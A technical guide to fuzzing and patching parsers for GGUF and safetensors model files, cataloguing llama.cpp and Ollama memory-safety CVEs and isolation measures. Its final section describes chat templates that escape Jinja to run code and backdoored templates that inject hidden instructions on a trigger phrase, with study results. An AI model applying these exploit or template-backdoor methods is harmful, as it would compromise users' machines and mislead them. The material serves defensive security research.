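The tester first picks the function that receives the file. Crucible's *Fuzzing llama.cpp*, a guide to a fuzzer for model files, uses `gguf_init_from_file`. The test program also calls the functions that fetch individual metadata values, because a parser can accept a file and then fail when its contents are read. For a Rust parser that accepts a block of bytes, as safetensors does, the test program can be a few lines long, like the example in Trail of Bits' *cargo-fuzz*.

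A library may have several entry points, and its fuzzer may not test all of them. The C++ parser safetensors-cpp has an older C++ interface and a newer C interface, but its fuzzer tests only the older one. According to *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, the C interface had gone about seven months without fuzzing when a researcher found an out-of-bounds read in it.

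### Collecting small valid files

The fuzzer starts from valid files, called seeds. Crucible generates about 50, including one for each type of metadata value and one for each quantization type. Seeds should be small because almost every byte of a real model belongs to a weight, and changing a weight doesn't test the parser.

The tester should check that the parser accepts every seed, because it is easy to write a seed incorrectly. For example, the table of value types in Crucible's *GGUF Format* lists a 16-bit floating-point type that GGUF doesn't have, which shifts the numbers of all the types after it by one. A seed written from this table would label its strings as arrays, and the parser would probably reject it before reaching the code the test is meant to exercise. Crucible's code may use the right numbers, and loading the seeds once would show whether it does.

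### Changing one field at a time

The 288-byte GGUF file described earlier starts with this 24-byte header:

```
47 47 55 46   03 00 00 00   02 00 00 00 00 00 00 00   02 00 00 00 00 00 00 00
```

These are the magic number, version 3, two tensors and two metadata pairs. A file of random bytes has a 1 in 2³² chance of starting with the right magic number. At 1,000 files a second, the target speed in Crucible's guide, getting one file past this check would take about 50 days on average.

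Crucible's documentation argues that generic fuzzers such as AFL++ and libFuzzer waste most of their time this way, but that is too harsh if they start from valid seeds, since most changes then leave the magic number intact. Length fields are a more persistent obstacle. In the example, the first metadata key has 20 characters, and an eight-byte field records that length. Changing any of the upper seven bytes makes the recorded length exceed the rest of the file, so the parser stops there. Changing the lowest byte makes the parser read every later field from the wrong position.

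A structure-aware fuzzer reads the seed into separate fields, changes one and writes the file out again. If it replaces a key with a longer one, it can update the length too, so that the parser still finds the next field. It can also make a field wrong on purpose and keep the rest valid. Here is what llama.cpp's April 2026 reader would do with some changes to the header:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
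| First byte of the magic number | The reader rejects the file immediately |
| Metadata count from 2 to −1 (eight bytes of `FF`) | The reader rejects the negative count |
| Metadata count from 2 to 1 | The reader takes the second metadata pair for a tensor with four dimensions, whose product overflows, and rejects it |
| Tensor count from 2 to 3 | The reader takes padding and weights for the length of a third tensor's name. Unless the first three bytes of weights are all 0, the length is over a trillion and the reader rejects it |
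| Tensor count from 2 to 1 | The reader accepts the file but loads the wrong weights for tensor `a` |

In the last case, the descriptions end earlier, so the parser reads the tensor data from position 160 instead of 192 and loads part of the description of `b` as weights. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would miss this error because the parser doesn't crash.

A random one-byte change to the 288-byte file has a 1 in 144 chance of hitting the lowest byte of one of the two counts. In a 4 GB model, the chance would be one in two billion.

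### Detecting memory errors

A C or C++ program can read outside its memory and keep running, so testers compile the parser with sanitizers, which add runtime checks. AddressSanitizer places forbidden zones around blocks of memory and stops the program if the program accesses one. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer reports operations whose result the language doesn't define, such as signed integer overflow. Its standard checks don't report unsigned overflow, because C and C++ define that as wrapping around. Parsers often calculate sizes with unsigned numbers, so the separate check for unsigned overflow is worth turning on.

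Limiting the time and memory each test can use catches files that make the parser hang or request a terabyte of memory. *MemVanta* (2026), a paper on running GGUF models with little memory, also recommends testing what happens when a memory request fails, because the code that handles these failures runs more often on small machines.

### From a failure to a permanent test

A testing campaign can produce dozens of failing files with the same cause. Crucible groups them by the functions that were running when the parser crashed. The tester then reduces one file from each group by undoing changes that aren't needed to reproduce the failure. For example, *GGUF tensor-offset out-of-bounds PoC* describes a 160-byte file in which only one tensor's offset is wrong, so it is easy to see which check is missing.

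Automatic severity scores are less reliable. Crucible scores every overflow of a heap buffer (a block of memory requested while the program runs) at 9.8 out of 10. OSV scores a real heap overflow in llama.cpp at 7.8, because the attacker has to get a user to open the file.

The reduced file, or code that creates it, should become a regression test, which developers run after each change to check that the fault hasn't returned. Gaessler (2024), in *tests*, added a suite of GGUF tests to llama.cpp. The code, in Debian's *test-gguf.cpp*, names each malformed file after its fault, such as a bad magic number. To test a negative metadata count, the copy in *test gguf* writes −1 as the count and keeps the rest of the header valid. A later llama.cpp commit, *GGUF*, fixed the handling of files that declare version 0 and added such a file to the tests.

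The safetensors library has similar handwritten tests alongside the property tests from its audit. Two of them, in *safetensors/tensor.rs* on docs.rs, check different multiplications for overflow. With the shape [2, 2⁶⁴ − 2], the number of elements overflows. With [2, 2⁶³ − 1], the number of elements just fits into 64 bits, but the tensor's size does not. Removing either overflow check would make a test fail.

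### The same bad field in Rust and in C++

Suppose a file is 100 bytes long but declares a 1,000-byte header, and the parser doesn't compare the two. In Rust, ordinary slicing of those 1,000 bytes from the file's data causes a panic. The safetensors library instead uses a method that returns `None`, which it turns into the error `InvalidHeaderLength`. A C++ program that copies 1,000 bytes from the same place reads 900 bytes past the end of the data. If it copies them into a 100-byte buffer, it also overwrites 900 bytes of other data.

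The tester has to decide what counts as a failure. In a Rust parser, any panic should count, because a panic can still take down a server. The test build should also enable overflow checks, because without them a wrapped size like the one in *safetensors-poc* may not cause a failure until much later.

### Valid fields that contradict each other

A tensor count of 1 is a perfectly good value, but in the example it contradicts the rest of the file. In a talk at the 2026 CanSecWest security conference, Keys argued that such contradictions are a recurring weakness of inference software (programs that run trained models), including vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Keys identified three patterns, which could look like this in a GGUF file:

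- Extent disagreement: a tensor's shape requires more bytes than the file has for it.
- Cardinality mismatch: the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens but only 31,999 scores.
- Invalid index domain: the token that ends a text has the ID 32,000, but the last token in the vocabulary is number 31,999.

Checking each field separately would miss all of these contradictions. The parser may also accept them and pass the values to code that mishandles them, as in the GPTQModel case, where the out-of-bounds read happened on the GPU. Tests for contradictions therefore have to use the loaded model as well as parse the file. Crucible devotes only 10% of its changes to contradictions, although its documentation calls them the place "where the worst bugs hide".

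Keys' method separates a suspicion based on the source code from evidence that a file can get the bad value past the loader, that the value reaches the vulnerable native code, and that it does harm there. It also uses matched controls. For example, a file with two contradictory fields can be compared with one that is identical except that the fields agree. If both files fail, the contradiction isn't the cause.

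According to Openwall's advisory, llama.cpp does not check the type of a metadata value, which might lead to a division by zero. But the April 2026 reader rejects unknown types, so the division by zero remains only a suspicion.

### Comparing two parsers

Differential testing runs two parsers on the same file and compares the results. Both should reject the file, or both should accept it and report the same metadata and tensors, including their types, shapes and bytes. This catches errors that don't cause a crash. A GGUF parser that required the file to end after the last tensor would reject the example with a tensor count of 1, and the disagreement with llama.cpp would reveal the problem.

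*Proof of Concept* describes a subtler disagreement between llama.cpp and its Python reader. GGUF stores the length of each metadata key, so a key may contain a zero byte. llama.cpp compares whole keys when it checks for duplicates, but when it looks up certain reserved keys, it compares them only up to the first zero byte, as C programs traditionally do with text. Two keys can therefore pass the duplicate check and later be treated as the same key, and the one that comes first in the file may determine the setting. The Python reader always compares whole keys, so if the setting is the alignment, the two programs could look for the weights in different places.

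How a parser rejects a file also matters. *fastsafetensors header DoS* describes a file of about 80 bytes with an invalid data type. The official safetensors library returns an error that the calling program can handle, while fastsafetensors raises an exception that its loader doesn't catch. Both reject the file, so the uncaught exception is a minor fault unless it stops a server that other people are using.

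Some disagreements between parsers are deliberate, such as llama.cpp rejecting nested arrays, so the tester has to check the specification to decide which parser is wrong. Agreement between parsers is also weak evidence that they are correct if they share code. Ollama, a program for running models locally, includes its own copy of GGML, so comparing that copy with llama.cpp would miss any mistake they share.

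### What campaigns have found

The security company FuzzingLabs reviewed Ollama from October 2024 to February 2025 and found seven vulnerabilities. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz describe two of them in *Breaking AI Inference Systems*. A malicious server could exhaust Ollama's memory with compressed data, and Ollama could send a user's access token to the wrong server. Neither vulnerability is in a file parser. Another company's AI code scanner later reproduced the token vulnerability, and that company's report received the CVE.

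The team later found the flaw most relevant to GGUF while fuzzing Ollama with malformed model files to prepare for the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin. Ollama's outer layer, written in Go, accepted metadata fields that were too long. The C++ code beneath relied on the Go code to check them and copied one into a fixed-size buffer, overwriting neighbouring memory. A fuzzer aimed only at the Go layer would have missed the flaw, because that layer accepted the file without an error. Ollama's developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite two weeks before the contest.

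Other campaigns looked for vulnerabilities without malforming files. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, varied the content and timing of simultaneous requests to vLLM and SGLang and found 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers confirmed. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, found 10 in llama.cpp by examining three places where data or control passes into its native code, including GGUF metadata. They found the most serious ones, in which one thread frees memory that another is still using, by reading the code and imagining both threads' steps on one timeline. Feeding files to a parser one at a time would not reveal these bugs.

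### When nothing crashes

Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested GGUF loading by altering particular fields of valid files, such as dimensions and offsets, and by running AFL++ for 24 hours with both sanitizers on. In more than 12 million runs, the parser never crashed or accepted a malformed file, and the sanitizers reported no errors. This is decent evidence that the version they tested had no shallow memory errors, but, as the paper acknowledges, it does not prove that the parser is secure. They also found that one user of llama.cpp's server could restore another user's saved conversation, a flaw unrelated to parsing.

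The number of runs is also a poor measure of how much code they tested. OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software, runs several fuzzers on llama.cpp. Fuzz Introspector (2026) reports that on 12 April, two of the fuzzers that load models had covered only 5.5% of the functions they could reach. A single obstacle blocked 7,449 of the 7,681 function calls in one of them. A third, which also tries to run the model, covered 22.8%. The three together had executed 87 of the 1,942 lines that read a model's settings. Even if these fuzzers ran for months without a crash, the developers would learn almost nothing about the remaining lines.

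A tester can check that a setup can find flaws by running it on an old version of the parser with a known one. Crucible's guide suggests a llama.cpp release for this and says the first crash should come within an hour. If none comes, a clean run on the current version is little evidence that the parser is free of flaws.

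## Patching programs that read GGUF files

If a program mishandles the numbers in a GGUF file, the file can cause it to overwrite its own memory or copy private data into its output, even though the format has no way to specify a function for the program to call. llama.cpp and Ollama have both had flaws of this kind. Developers have fixed most of the known ones, but many other applications contain copies of the same code, and their users often can't tell whether those copies include the fixes.

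### A small buffer for an enormous tensor

In CVE-2026-33298, the mistake was in `ggml_nbytes`, the function that calculates how many bytes a tensor takes. The official CVE record, GitHub's *llama.cpp has a Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow* (2026), describes dimensions that made the function return 4 MB for a tensor whose true size was in the exabytes. Suppose a tensor of 32-bit numbers has 2⁶² + 2²⁰ elements:

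1. The reader multiplies the dimensions and checks that the number of elements fits in a signed 64-bit integer. The largest such integer is 2⁶³ − 1, so the check passes.
2. `ggml_nbytes` calculates the size at 4 bytes per element. The right answer is 2⁶⁴ + 2²², about 18 exabytes. A 64-bit variable loses the 2⁶⁴ and keeps 2²², which is 4 MiB.
3. The program uses this result in its memory checks. A file with 4 MiB of data seems to contain the whole tensor, and a buffer of 4 MiB seems large enough to hold it.
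4. Later code processes the tensor according to its dimensions, which are still enormous, and continues past the end of the buffer.

The memory checks compared the right quantities, but an overflow had already made one of the values wrong. More checks of the same kind would also have passed, so the code has to detect the overflow when it does the calculation.

llama.cpp's developers fixed the flaw in build b7824. GitHub published the record on 24 March 2026, at least 12 days after the fix became available, since a later build was already out on 12 March. The record notes that a proof of concept exists.

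### From overwritten memory to running code

To run code through an out-of-bounds write, an attacker has to control what memory the program overwrites and what it writes there. *Lethal Language Models* (Gerste, 2025) demonstrates this with Ollama 0.6.8.

For one type of vision model, Ollama read a list of layer numbers from the GGUF metadata. It used each number as a position in a list of true-or-false values, without checking that the position existed. C++ stores each value in such a list as a single bit, so a number that was too large set one bit to 1 somewhere beyond the list. Someone could set many bits of their choice by putting many such numbers in a file.

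Nearby memory held a table of addresses that Ollama used to find its arithmetic functions. Changing an address in this table made Ollama jump elsewhere the next time it used that entry. The file contained no code. Instead, Gerste made Ollama run fragments of its own code in an order that ended with an operating-system command.

Gerste's demonstration, however, used a copy of Ollama compiled without address randomization. The official release loads its code at random addresses, which an attacker must learn before redirecting the program to a particular place. Ollama also starts a separate process to run a model, and each new process has a new memory layout. The flaw alone was therefore not enough to take over a normal installation, but an attacker could combine it with a second flaw that reveals addresses. llama.cpp later turned out to have such a flaw. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b5702–b7653 Out-of-Bounds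 Read Information Disclosure* (2026) describes how a crafted file of saved server state could make addresses appear in the server's log.

### Two years of parser flaws

Researchers at the data company Databricks reported an early group of GGUF flaws. Willison's *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities* quotes one of the researchers, Neil Archibald, as saying that GGML did not validate its input enough, so parsing a file could corrupt memory. The researchers told the developers on 23 January 2024, and patches followed on 29 January.

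Similar mistakes kept appearing. Debian's bug report *llama.cpp* (2025), from June, described a flaw in how llama.cpp loads a model's vocabulary. The program converted a token's length from a 64-bit number to a signed 32-bit one before comparing it with the space available, so a very large length could become small or negative and pass the comparison. Build b5662 fixed this.

The next flaw, CVE-2025-53630, was an integer overflow in the GGUF parser itself. Its fix missed similar calculations in the same file, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database. An attacker could still make the program request too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes past the end of that memory. Build b8146 fixed the remaining calculations and added the other protections described earlier.

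A GGUF file can also crash a program when its size calculation is correct and nothing overflows. *Unrecoverable Process Abort via Oversized Tensor Allocation* describes a 96-byte file that declares a tensor of 500 billion numbers, about 2 TB. llama.cpp requests the memory, fails to get it and stops the whole process, and an application that has llama.cpp built in cannot catch the error. This is far less serious than memory corruption, but one such file could shut down a service that loads its users' models.

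Openwall's advisory of 15 May 2026 lists six problems, one rated critical, two high and three medium. They include the missing limits on alignment and on dimensions in the Python reader, described earlier. Another concerns counts too large for a signed 64-bit variable, although they are stored in one. Openwall published the advisory on the day an AI agent found the problems, so the developers had no time to respond. The advisory lists the alignment problem as a CVE candidate but gives no CVE numbers.

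### How a model file leaked Ollama's memory

CVE-2026-7482, also called Bleeding Llama, let an attacker read Ollama's memory. When Ollama converted a model's weights to another data type, it relied on each tensor's declared shape without checking that the file contained enough data.

*Bleeding Llama* (Suiche, 2026) gives an example of a tensor declared as 4,096 16-bit numbers, which need 8,192 bytes, in a file that contains only 256 bytes of data for it. When Ollama converts the tensor to 32-bit numbers, it reads 7,936 bytes past the end of the data and stores them as weights in the new model. This conversion loses no information, unlike most quantization, so anyone with the new model can recover the original bytes. An attacker can get the model by telling Ollama to upload it to a server they control.

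According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482*, the leaked memory can include API keys, system prompts and other users' conversations. Ollama's standard version requires no authentication to create or upload a model. Suiche estimates that roughly 300,000 servers on the internet are potentially vulnerable. Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1.

llama.cpp did not have this flaw because its reader compares every read with the number of bytes left in the file. Ollama's developers lost that protection when they rewrote the loader in Go, which is generally a safer language than C++. Suiche's post, written by an AI agent, illustrates the leak with Go code that leaves old data in a newly created buffer. But Go clears new buffers, so that code would leak only zeros. Red Hat's description, in which the program reads past the end of an existing buffer, is more plausible.

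Suiche also provides a scanner that compares each tensor's declared size with the data in the file. It should detect files that exploit this flaw, but it is not a complete GGUF validator. For quantized tensors, it checks only that the total number of weights is a multiple of the block size, so it would accept the tensor with two rows of 48 weights that llama.cpp rejects.

### Which flaws concern the format

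Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera published their ten llama.cpp CVEs in August 2026. Only one of the ten clearly depends on a model file. The others would exist even if llama.cpp read its weights from safetensors. The table groups flaws by trigger.

| Trigger | Flaw | What goes wrong | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file | Databricks findings | GGML doesn't validate the file enough | Patched 29 January 2024 |
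| Model file | CVE-2025-49847 | A token's length passes a faulty check | Fixed in b5662 |
| Model file | CVE-2025-53630 and CVE-2026-27940 | Overflow leads to too small a buffer | Fully fixed in b8146 |
| Model file | CVE-2026-33298 | Overflow in a tensor's size | Fixed in b7824 |
| Model file | CVE-2026-7482 | Ollama reads past the tensor data | Fixed in Ollama 0.17.1 |
| Model file | CVE-2026-52131 | The parser stops the program | Affects b5693 and earlier |
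| Model file, in the Android sample | CVE-2026-70639 | The app uses a model that failed to load, and crashes | Old sample removed in b7446 |
| Other actions in the Android sample | CVE-2026-43622, 70638 and 70640 | Memory errors, including use of freed memory | Old sample removed in b7446 |
| Values from the calling program | CVE-2026-43627 | Overflow leads to too small a buffer | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
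| Saved server state | CVE-2026-43629 | Write past a buffer | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| Saved server state | CVE-2026-43630 | Read past an array | Patched |
| Server request | CVE-2026-21869 | A negative number leads to an out-of-bounds write | No fix when published in January 2026 |
| Server request | CVE-2026-43628 | Read before the start of a buffer | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
| Server request | CVE-2026-43631 and 43632 | Use of freed memory | Unpatched on 1 June 2026 |
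| RPC message | CVE-2026-34159 | The program skips its bounds checks | Fixed in b8492 |
| RPC message | CVE-2026-137567 | Write to a chosen address | Fixed in b12658 |

The Android flaws are in sample code that shows how to connect llama.cpp to an app. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-43622 Detail*, the sample allocates memory using C's method but frees it using C++'s, which damages the allocator's records. CraftedSignal's *Memory Management Vulnerability in llama.cpp Android JNI Wrapper* (2026) lists CVE-2026-70638 alongside CVE-2026-43622. A corrupt or incomplete model file is enough to trigger CVE-2026-70639, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-70639* (2026), so an interrupted download could crash the app without any attacker.

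The two most serious server flaws in Cyera's list involve an option that unloads an idle model to save memory. The server checks that the model is loaded, starts to read a long request and then looks up the text in the model's vocabulary. If another thread unloads the model between the check and the lookup, the server uses memory that it has already freed. Tokarev and Itach got their own data into the freed memory about once in 100 attempts and stopped before running code. VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free in Tokenization Endpoints* (2026) lists six server functions with the same fault. An attacker can reach these flaws over the network only if the option is on, and Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631* notes that the time window for an attack is narrow.

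An attacker can exploit the older server flaw, CVE-2026-21869, with a request alone. Debian's *llama.cpp* (2026) reports that the server accepts a negative number of tokens to discard, and writes outside its memory when the conversation fills the available space.

The RPC component lets one computer send calculations to another. Vulners' *CVE-2026-34159 llama.cpp* describes how a message with one field set to 0 bypassed all bounds checks. The newest flaw in the table was published on 26 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) reports that a request to copy data into a tensor with no elements could write to addresses outside the server's buffer. The flaw scores 9.3, and anyone who can connect to the RPC server can try to exploit it.

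### The five flaws without a patch

On 1 June, Tokarev and Itach tested build b9445 and found five of their ten flaws unpatched. They published their own patches for these five. As of 14 August, VulnCheck's *llama.cpp b1283–b9058 Integer Overflow in llama_batch_init() Function* (2026), on CVE-2026-43627, and *llama.cpp b3978–b9058 Integer Underflow via DRY Sampler* (2026), on CVE-2026-43628, still listed only Cyera's patches. The record for the saved-state flaw that Cyera had found patched links to a fix by llama.cpp's own developers.

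Both of these records list affected builds only up to b9058, although Tokarev and Itach found the flaws in b9445. The record for the six server functions calls b9060 "the latest", which suggests that the ranges end at what was then the newest build, not at a fix. A vulnerability scanner relying on these ranges could wrongly report a later build as safe. Anyone using a later build should look for each fix in the code.

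### Why a fix may not reach the user

Tokarev and Itach say that Ollama, LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects are built on llama.cpp. Each project's developers decide when to update their copy of it. llama.cpp had at least 3,200 releases between 1 June and late November 2026, or about 18 a day, so developers who want to test a version before adopting it have to skip most releases.

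The Android sample is worse because developers copied it into dozens of projects and can't update it as they would a library. llama.cpp's developers replaced the old sample in b7446, but this didn't fix the copies. The replacement doesn't fully protect memory shared between threads, so Tokarev and Itach consider CVE-2026-70640 only partly patched.

Linux distributions have to identify the affected packages themselves. Red Hat (2026) lists five dependent entries for CVE-2026-43627. Chamberlain (2026), who opened one of them, notes that package maintainers must find out whether the flaw affects their package. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-43627* (2026) listed its llama.cpp package as "needs evaluation" on 7 August.

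A scanner that searches for CVEs will also miss flaws without a CVE number, such as the patched out-of-bounds read in the GGUF parser that Cybersecurity Help's *Denial of service in llama.cpp* (2025) describes. Other flaws get a number very late. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) appeared in September 2026 for builds up to b5693, which dates from mid-2025. Three of the numbers first reserved for Cyera's findings seem to have changed before publication, so a search for the old ones may find nothing.

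Severity scores do not help much in deciding what to patch first. An OSV entry for a flaw that stops the program scores it as a leak of confidential data with no effect on availability. VulnCheck's record for CVE-2026-43628 describes an attack by HTTP request but scores it as a local attack that requires action by a user. It is safer to sort flaws by which input triggers them and whether an attacker can supply it.

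### What the maintainers promise

In early 2026, llama.cpp's *Security Policy* promised only reasonable effort from the volunteers who maintain the project. It asked researchers to report flaws privately, include a working demonstration and allow at least 90 days for a fix. The policy covered the core library, the GGML code, the Python GGUF package and most of the server. It excluded the server's web interface, experimental features and server bugs that only cause denial of service.

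The llama.cpp maintainers say users should always run untrusted models in a sandbox, meaning an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine. They also advise against using the RPC component or the server on an untrusted network. Under their policy, problems covered by this advice do not count as vulnerabilities. A strict reading could exclude every flaw that a malicious model file triggers, but the developers have continued to fix such flaws.

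llama.cpp's security policy became stricter in several steps. An earlier version, *SECURITY.md*, allowed researchers to use AI if they disclosed it and checked the results by hand. On 11 January 2026 the project accepted a change by ngxson (2026), *security*, that narrowed what counts as a vulnerability. The policy of early 2026 rejected reports written entirely by AI. By July, according to *Unrecoverable Process Abort*, the project ignored private reports and asked people to submit patches publicly. That month, Corona (2026) followed the project's instructions and reported a flaw as a public issue, *User prompt injection (CSRF) of the llama-server's Web UI (llama.cpp)*.

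These changes are understandable. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models to search for flaws in open-source software. A small group of volunteers can't investigate them all within a deadline. But when flaws are reported publicly, attackers may learn of them before a fix exists, and the applications that embed llama.cpp then need more time to adopt the fix.

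Cyera's private disclosure went badly even before the policy changed. Tokarev and Itach reported the first flaw, CVE-2026-43627, in July 2025, and the maintainers closed the report without a fix on 5 January 2026. The researchers submitted the Android flaws two days later, and the maintainers closed those reports the same day because they had already replaced the sample. Around May, they also closed the report on the idle-model flaw without a fix. MITRE, which runs the CVE program, never assigned CVE numbers despite months of requests, so the researchers turned to the security company VulnCheck.

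The maintainers had a reasonable case for closing some of these reports. CVE-2026-43627 occurs only if the calling program passes absurd values to a library function, and the Android report concerned code they had already removed. They had a weaker case for closing the report on the idle-model flaw, since an attacker could reach it over the network and might be able to run code.

More flaws may yet be disclosed. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-31124* (2026) lists, without details, a flaw reported on 22 May that an attacker can exploit only if a user takes some action. vuln.today's *ZDI-CAN-30902* (2026) lists another, reported the same day, that can be exploited over the network. The developers had until 19 September to publish a fix for each.

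### Finding the build inside an application

An application's own version number rarely shows which llama.cpp build it contains. To find out:

1. Check whether the application has its own GGUF reader. Ollama does, so its users need Ollama 0.17.1 or later regardless of which llama.cpp code it includes. VulnCheck's records also use the number 0.17.1, but there it is the last affected version in a numbering scheme for llama.cpp.
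2. Look for the llama.cpp build number. llama.cpp's own programs print it with the `--version` option, and other applications may write it to their logs when they load a model. An application may include several copies, such as one for each type of GPU.
3. If the application is open source, look in its repository for the llama.cpp commit it uses. In a copy of the llama.cpp repository, the command `git merge-base --is-ancestor`, followed by the fix and then that commit, shows whether the code includes the fix.
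4. Compare the build with the table. For the model-file flaws in llama.cpp that have a known fixed build, b8146 is the minimum. It doesn't cover the 96-byte file or everything in Openwall's advisory.
5. For a Linux package, check the distribution's security tracker and the package's changelog. Debian's *CVE-2025-53630* gives the fixed version as `5882+dfsg-1`, which starts with the build number. It also lists a separate ggml package, so an administrator should check both. A security update from Fedora still had the old number b4094, probably because the packagers added fixes to the old code.

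If none of this identifies the build, it is safest to treat the application as unpatched.

### Isolating the process that loads models

Isolation limits the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet as well as from unpatched ones. Someone who loads models from strangers can set it up as follows:

1. Run the loader as a separate process, under an account with no special rights. A container is a reasonable minimum. A virtual machine is stronger because a container shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.
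2. Give the process read access to the model file and nothing else it doesn't need. If the server saves its state, keep other users from writing to that directory, since CVE-2026-43629 requires such access.
3. Keep passwords and API keys out of the process, including its environment variables. Bleeding Llama could leak only what was in Ollama's memory.
4. Block outgoing connections. This would have prevented Ollama from uploading the leaked data to an attacker's server.
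5. Limit the memory the process can use and restart it if it stops. A file that crashes the loader then interrupts one job and not the whole service.
6. Use a new process for each user's model, so that a leak cannot expose another user's conversation. As Gerste found, a new process also makes addresses harder to predict.
7. Accept connections only from the same computer or through a proxy that checks who is connecting. Leave the idle-unloading option and the RPC component off.

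A model that needs a GPU weakens this isolation because the process must access the GPU's driver, which usually runs with high privileges. It is safer to load a file from an unknown source in a virtual machine without a GPU first. Many malformed files will fail there instead of on the machine that serves users, though a successful load doesn't show that a file is harmless.

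## Inspecting the chat template and unused bytes in a model file

A GGUF file can pass every check in an up-to-date parser and still carry an attack in its chat template or in the bytes after its last tensor. An attacker combined the two methods in November 2026.

### How a template builds the model's input

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages. Each message has some text and a role, usually "system" for standing instructions from whoever set up the application, "user" for the person typing, or "assistant" for the model. The model can't read a list. It reads one long text and continues it, so the template has to join the messages together and mark where each one begins and ends. A very simple template could look like this:

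```
{% for m in messages %}BEGIN {{ m.role }}: {{ m.content }} END {% endfor %}BEGIN assistant:
```

The part between `for` and `endfor` runs once for each message, and Jinja replaces the expressions in double braces with the message's role and text. Suppose the system message is "Answer briefly." and the user asks "What is a tensor?" The model then receives:

```
BEGIN system: Answer briefly. END BEGIN user: What is a tensor? END BEGIN assistant:
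```

The text stops just after the start of an assistant message, so the model writes that message next. Real templates mark the boundaries with special tokens that the model learned in training, and a model performs worse if the markers are wrong. Many templates also format tool descriptions, images and reasoning, and some are hundreds of lines long.

The chat window shows the messages, not the text that the template makes from them. If a template adds a sentence to the system message, the user doesn't see it, and nothing in the model's input distinguishes it from the application developer's instructions.

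A hostile template can do harm in two ways. It can break out of the template engine and run code on the computer, or it can stay inside the engine and give the model hidden instructions. Developers can prevent escapes by restricting the engine, but this doesn't prevent hidden instructions, because templates are meant to add text.

### Templates that escape the engine

Jinja is a Python tool whose templates can read the attributes of Python objects and call their methods. A template can start with an ordinary string and follow a chain of attributes to Python functions that run operating-system commands. Jinja's sandboxed mode blocks the dangerous attributes, but the programmer has to choose it.

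According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, took the chat template from the GGUF metadata and gave it to an ordinary Jinja engine. The engine parsed the template when the model loaded and ran it when the program built a prompt, so an attacker's code in the template would run at the start of the first conversation. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2024-34359 llama-cpp-python* lists version 0.2.30 as the first affected. Version 0.2.72 fixed the flaw in May 2024.

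Almost two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang. MITRE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026), published on 20 April, describes an unsandboxed template engine in the function for reranking, which sorts search results by how well they match a query. According to an advisory from CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), the attacker publishes a GGUF file whose template contains hostile code and a phrase that makes SGLang take the vulnerable path. Once someone loads the model, the code runs when the server receives a reranking request. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and affects versions before 0.5.11, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*.

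SGLang's flaw was in a function that created its own Jinja engine, so a sandbox in the ordinary chat code would not have protected it. A review of a Python program that loads models should therefore cover every place where the program creates a Jinja engine.

Programs written in C++ are less exposed. Düzgün explains that they run templates in a restricted engine that doesn't use Python, so templates that attack Python's internals don't work there.

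Scanners can also look for this kind of attack. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, a scanner rule for GGUF files, covers templates that a program runs outside a sandbox. But a template that adds a plain English sentence to the conversation contains no suspicious code for such a rule to find.

### Templates that give hidden instructions

The company Pillar Security demonstrated this attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) describes a GGUF copy of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with its weights unchanged and a few extra lines in its template. The model behaved normally when the user asked for a joke, but when the user asked for a web page, the template added an instruction to include a malicious script. Pillar chose Phi-4-mini because it needs a custom template to call tools, so users would not be surprised to find one.

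The demonstration also exploited Hugging Face's model pages, which showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository. A repository often contains the same model at several levels of quantization, each in its own file, so an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and a hostile one in the version that most people download. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, didn't show templates when users browsed for models.

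Pillar sells a product that detects such templates, so it has an interest in the threat looking serious. A larger study with researchers from Fujitsu is more informative. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, define a backdoored template T′ in terms of the original template T, a trigger phrase τ and a hidden instruction π. For a conversation m:

- T′(m) = T(m) with π added at the start as a system instruction, if the user's latest message contains τ
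- T′(m) = T(m), if it doesn't

The attacker chooses a trigger that the intended victims are likely to type anyway. In one test, "please answer precisely" activated a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. In another, "include references if relevant" activated an instruction to include the attacker's link. The study covered 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, with the clean or the backdoored template and with or without the trigger.

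The study also used two benchmarks to test three of the models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. AgentDojo gives agents tasks such as banking and booking travel, along with an attacker's goal that they should not pursue. In Agent Security Bench, each agent has one hostile tool among its legitimate ones.

| Test | Backdoored template, no trigger | Backdoored template with trigger |
|---|---|---|
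| Correct answers to factual questions | About 90%, as with the clean template | 15% |
| Answers with the attacker's link in plain view | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with the link in an invisible HTML comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with the link in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | 0.8% at most | Mistral-8B 61%, GPT-OSS-20B 69%, Qwen3-8B 19% |
| Agent Security Bench: attacks that succeed | 3.5%, 15% and 7% | 83%, 34% and 16% |

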